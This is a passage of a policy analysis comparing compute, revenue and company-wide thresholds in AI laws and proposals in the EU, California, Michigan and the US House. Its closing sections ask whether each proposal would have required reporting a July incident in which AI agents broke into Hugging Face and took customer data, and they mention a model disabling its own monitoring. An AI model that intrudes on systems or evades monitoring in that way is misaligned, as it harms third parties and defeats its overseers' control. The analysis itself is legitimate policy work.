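- results on benchmarks and other evaluations
- the model's reach among businesses and its number of registered users

This is the only power in any of the AI laws that could cover an efficiently trained general-purpose model without lowering the threshold for everyone. DeepSeek's R1 is an example of the kind of model it might be used for. Training its base model took about a third of the compute set by the EU's threshold, and R1 was among the strongest reasoning models available when it came out in January 2025. But providers don't have to notify the Commission about models below the threshold, so officials would have to notice such a model through public benchmarks or after something had gone wrong.

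Both powers are new, and the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026, so there has been little time to see how either is used.

Similar discretion in other fields has a poor record. Congress let the Federal Reserve apply strict standards to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets, and the Fed used the power sparingly until three banks in that range failed. British ministers could have put small services in the strictest tier because of their features alone, but they kept a floor of 7 million users. To regulate a firm below a threshold, an official must impose compliance costs on it before it has harmed anyone, and officials seem reluctant to do that. Companies above the threshold have a financial reason to seek an exemption, so providers will probably use rebuttal much more than the Commission uses designation.

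### Compute plus money

Most of California's requirements apply only when a model exceeds a compute threshold and its developer exceeds a revenue threshold, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. Requiring both tests covers fewer systems than using either test alone, so it catches fewer ordinary systems but misses more dangerous ones. Requiring only one of the two does the opposite. According to the California Legislature's analysis, late amendments raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold.

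Anthropic's framework would cover a developer that makes models that take more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute test. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, it applies to a company that spent at least $100 million over the past year, provided that at least one of its models cost $5 million.

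The table applies these tests to five invented developers.

| Developer | California's full duties | Anthropic's framework | Michigan's bill | EU's heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, best model 2 × 10^26, $20 billion of AI revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large company with efficient methods, best model 8 × 10^25, $20 billion of AI revenue | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research lab, model of 1.5 × 10^26, $100 million of revenue, $2 billion of research spending | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
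| Start-up, model of 3 × 10^25 costing $20 million, $50 million of revenue, $150 million of spending | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Small maker of an open model, 6 × 10^24, $30 million of spending | No | No | No | Only by designation |

California's revenue test oddly leaves the research lab with only the lighter duties of a frontier developer, even though the lab has one of the largest models in the table and is the kind of company that might build something dangerous before it has much to sell. Anthropic's spending alternative would cover the lab. Anthropic's compute threshold would also cover the second company, whose skilled engineers keep its compute below California's threshold.

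Financial measures have one clear advantage over compute: accountants already check them. But they measure the company's size rather than the model's abilities. None of the tests in the table catches a small developer of an open model, and no test based on wealth will.

A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists other signs of size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI and more than 500 employees in AI work. A commission could adjust the initiative's 10^26 compute threshold. A valuation test would cover the research lab early, but valuations also move with the stock market, so a company might enter and leave the tier without changing its models.

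### Duties on the whole company

Under California's incident-reporting duty, a company with one model above the compute threshold and nine below it may have to report only incidents involving the first. If the duty applied to the company as a whole, it would cover all ten models, and nobody would have to determine how much compute went into the model involved.

Such a duty could also cover models before release. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, cites Hugging Face's finding that only one of the two OpenAI models in the July break-in was already public. A duty that began at release would not have covered the other model.

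The EU's experience suggests that incidents also go unreported when a rule's scope is unclear. In LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch points to two other incidents that later became public. OpenAI did not report the first, which involved RubyGems in May 2026, and has not said whether it reported the second, a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Herbosch thinks uncertainty about what the law covers may be part of the reason.

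A more ambitious version would measure everything a company does with its chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log the GPU-hours, owner, chip type, model and data for every workload. Staff and AI classifiers would sort the workloads into those that make AI more capable and those that don't. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In their example, 64% of a company's compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers.

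Dean and Larsen wrote their proposal to verify a slowdown in AI development, but the log would also record computation that a training-compute threshold doesn't count, such as the computation that produces training data for another model. A company couldn't hide this work by splitting it between models. It could still rent chips elsewhere or label capability research as something else, and they discuss both. They estimate that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. The estimate is untested, since the proposal is less than three weeks old.

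Duties on the company are more burdensome where a firm has many harmless models, because someone has to decide what counts as an incident even for a spelling checker. They also need a rule for which companies to cover, and that rule can wrongly leave companies out because of their legal form as well as their size, as happened with the banks Signature and First Republic, which had no holding company. For AI, a rule based on company size would cover the smaller models of large companies but miss the models of small companies.

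### The dispute over 10^25

The American debate is about both where to set the compute threshold and which companies it should cover. Anthropic's framework would lower the threshold to 10^25 operations and keep a test of company size. The best evidence for the lower threshold came six months later with McCandlish's disclosure, which showed that a threshold of 10^26 leaves out most of this year's Claude models.

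Sacks's strongest point is his prediction, in an October post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St., that the draft bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, and better chips keep making it cheaper. In a few years, the compute test may exclude almost no one who trains a model. The dollar figure in Anthropic's framework rises only with inflation, so more companies will cross that too as the AI business grows.

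He also argues, according to EconoTimes, that richer companies absorb the costs of regulation more easily. This is right as arithmetic, since a compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.025% for one with $20 billion. A rule that burdens smaller rivals more would benefit Anthropic, whatever its motives.

The size test largely addresses Sacks's objection for now. Anthropic's framework doesn't cover the start-up in the table, though its model is three times above 10^25, and a company with $500 million of AI revenue would not normally be called a start-up. With this test, lowering the threshold mainly adds models from companies that are already large. The objection would be far stronger against a bill with no size test, and the draft Sacks attacked may differ from the June framework. The framework also leaves unclear whether a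 company that adapts someone else's 10^25 model has "developed" it. If so, many software companies could be covered once they were big enough.

The House draft, the Great American AI Act, keeps the 10^26 threshold. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it on 4 June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* lists reporting duties and mandatory outside audits among its provisions. The case for 10^26 is that developers would have only one count to make, since three states already use it, and that few systems would be covered needlessly. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thinks it would do net harm as written, because it would override so much state law. If the federal threshold went out of date and states could not set their own, only Congress could fix it.

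Other proposals do not address this question. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's June plan for specifying federal preemption in much more detail than its threshold definitions. Trahan has since released a revised FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal floor and add a category of catastrophic risk from AI that builds its own successors, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

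California's November recommendations go furthest, since the state would set baseline standards for every AI developer. A good argument for this is that developers would have no line to stay below, and an efficiently trained model wouldn't escape. The objection is that universal standards could cost too much. In the invented example of 200 models, the smallest justified a $50,000 duty but not a $2 million one, so universal standards can work if they are light. The Governor also proposes independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, which would be hard to justify for the smallest developers if it applied to everyone. The recommendations have political backing, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

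### Whether any proposal would have covered the July break-in

OpenAI is large enough for every proposal, so what matters is the incidents each one would make a company report.

| Proposal | Would OpenAI have had to report the Hugging Face break-in? |
|---|---|
| California's present law with the line lowered to 10^25 | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Anthropic's framework | Probably not |
| House draft, at 10^26 | Depends on its definition of an incident and on the models' compute, which is unknown |
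| OpenAI's August request to California | Yes, if the models count as frontier models |
| California's November recommendations | Probably, though there is no bill yet |

Anthropic's definition of a critical safety incident follows SB 53 closely, and loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The framework is wider in one respect, because any theft of a covered model's weights would count even if nobody were hurt. But in July the agents took Hugging Face's data and left no sign of having copied a model out of OpenAI. The break-in might have appeared in the risk report that Anthropic would require every six months, which has to cover loss of control and hacking.

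OpenAI proposed the change that best fits the case. Constantin reports that in August the company proposed extending SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and requiring developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Access to five customer datasets would meet that description, even with no injury and no billion-dollar loss. OpenAI had earlier opposed the law and was the first major AI company to ask for changes to it. Its proposal would not cover other kinds of near miss, such as a model that disables its own monitoring.

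A report would still have come late, because OpenAI learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face. California's recommendation that companies have verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models more directly addresses what failed in July.
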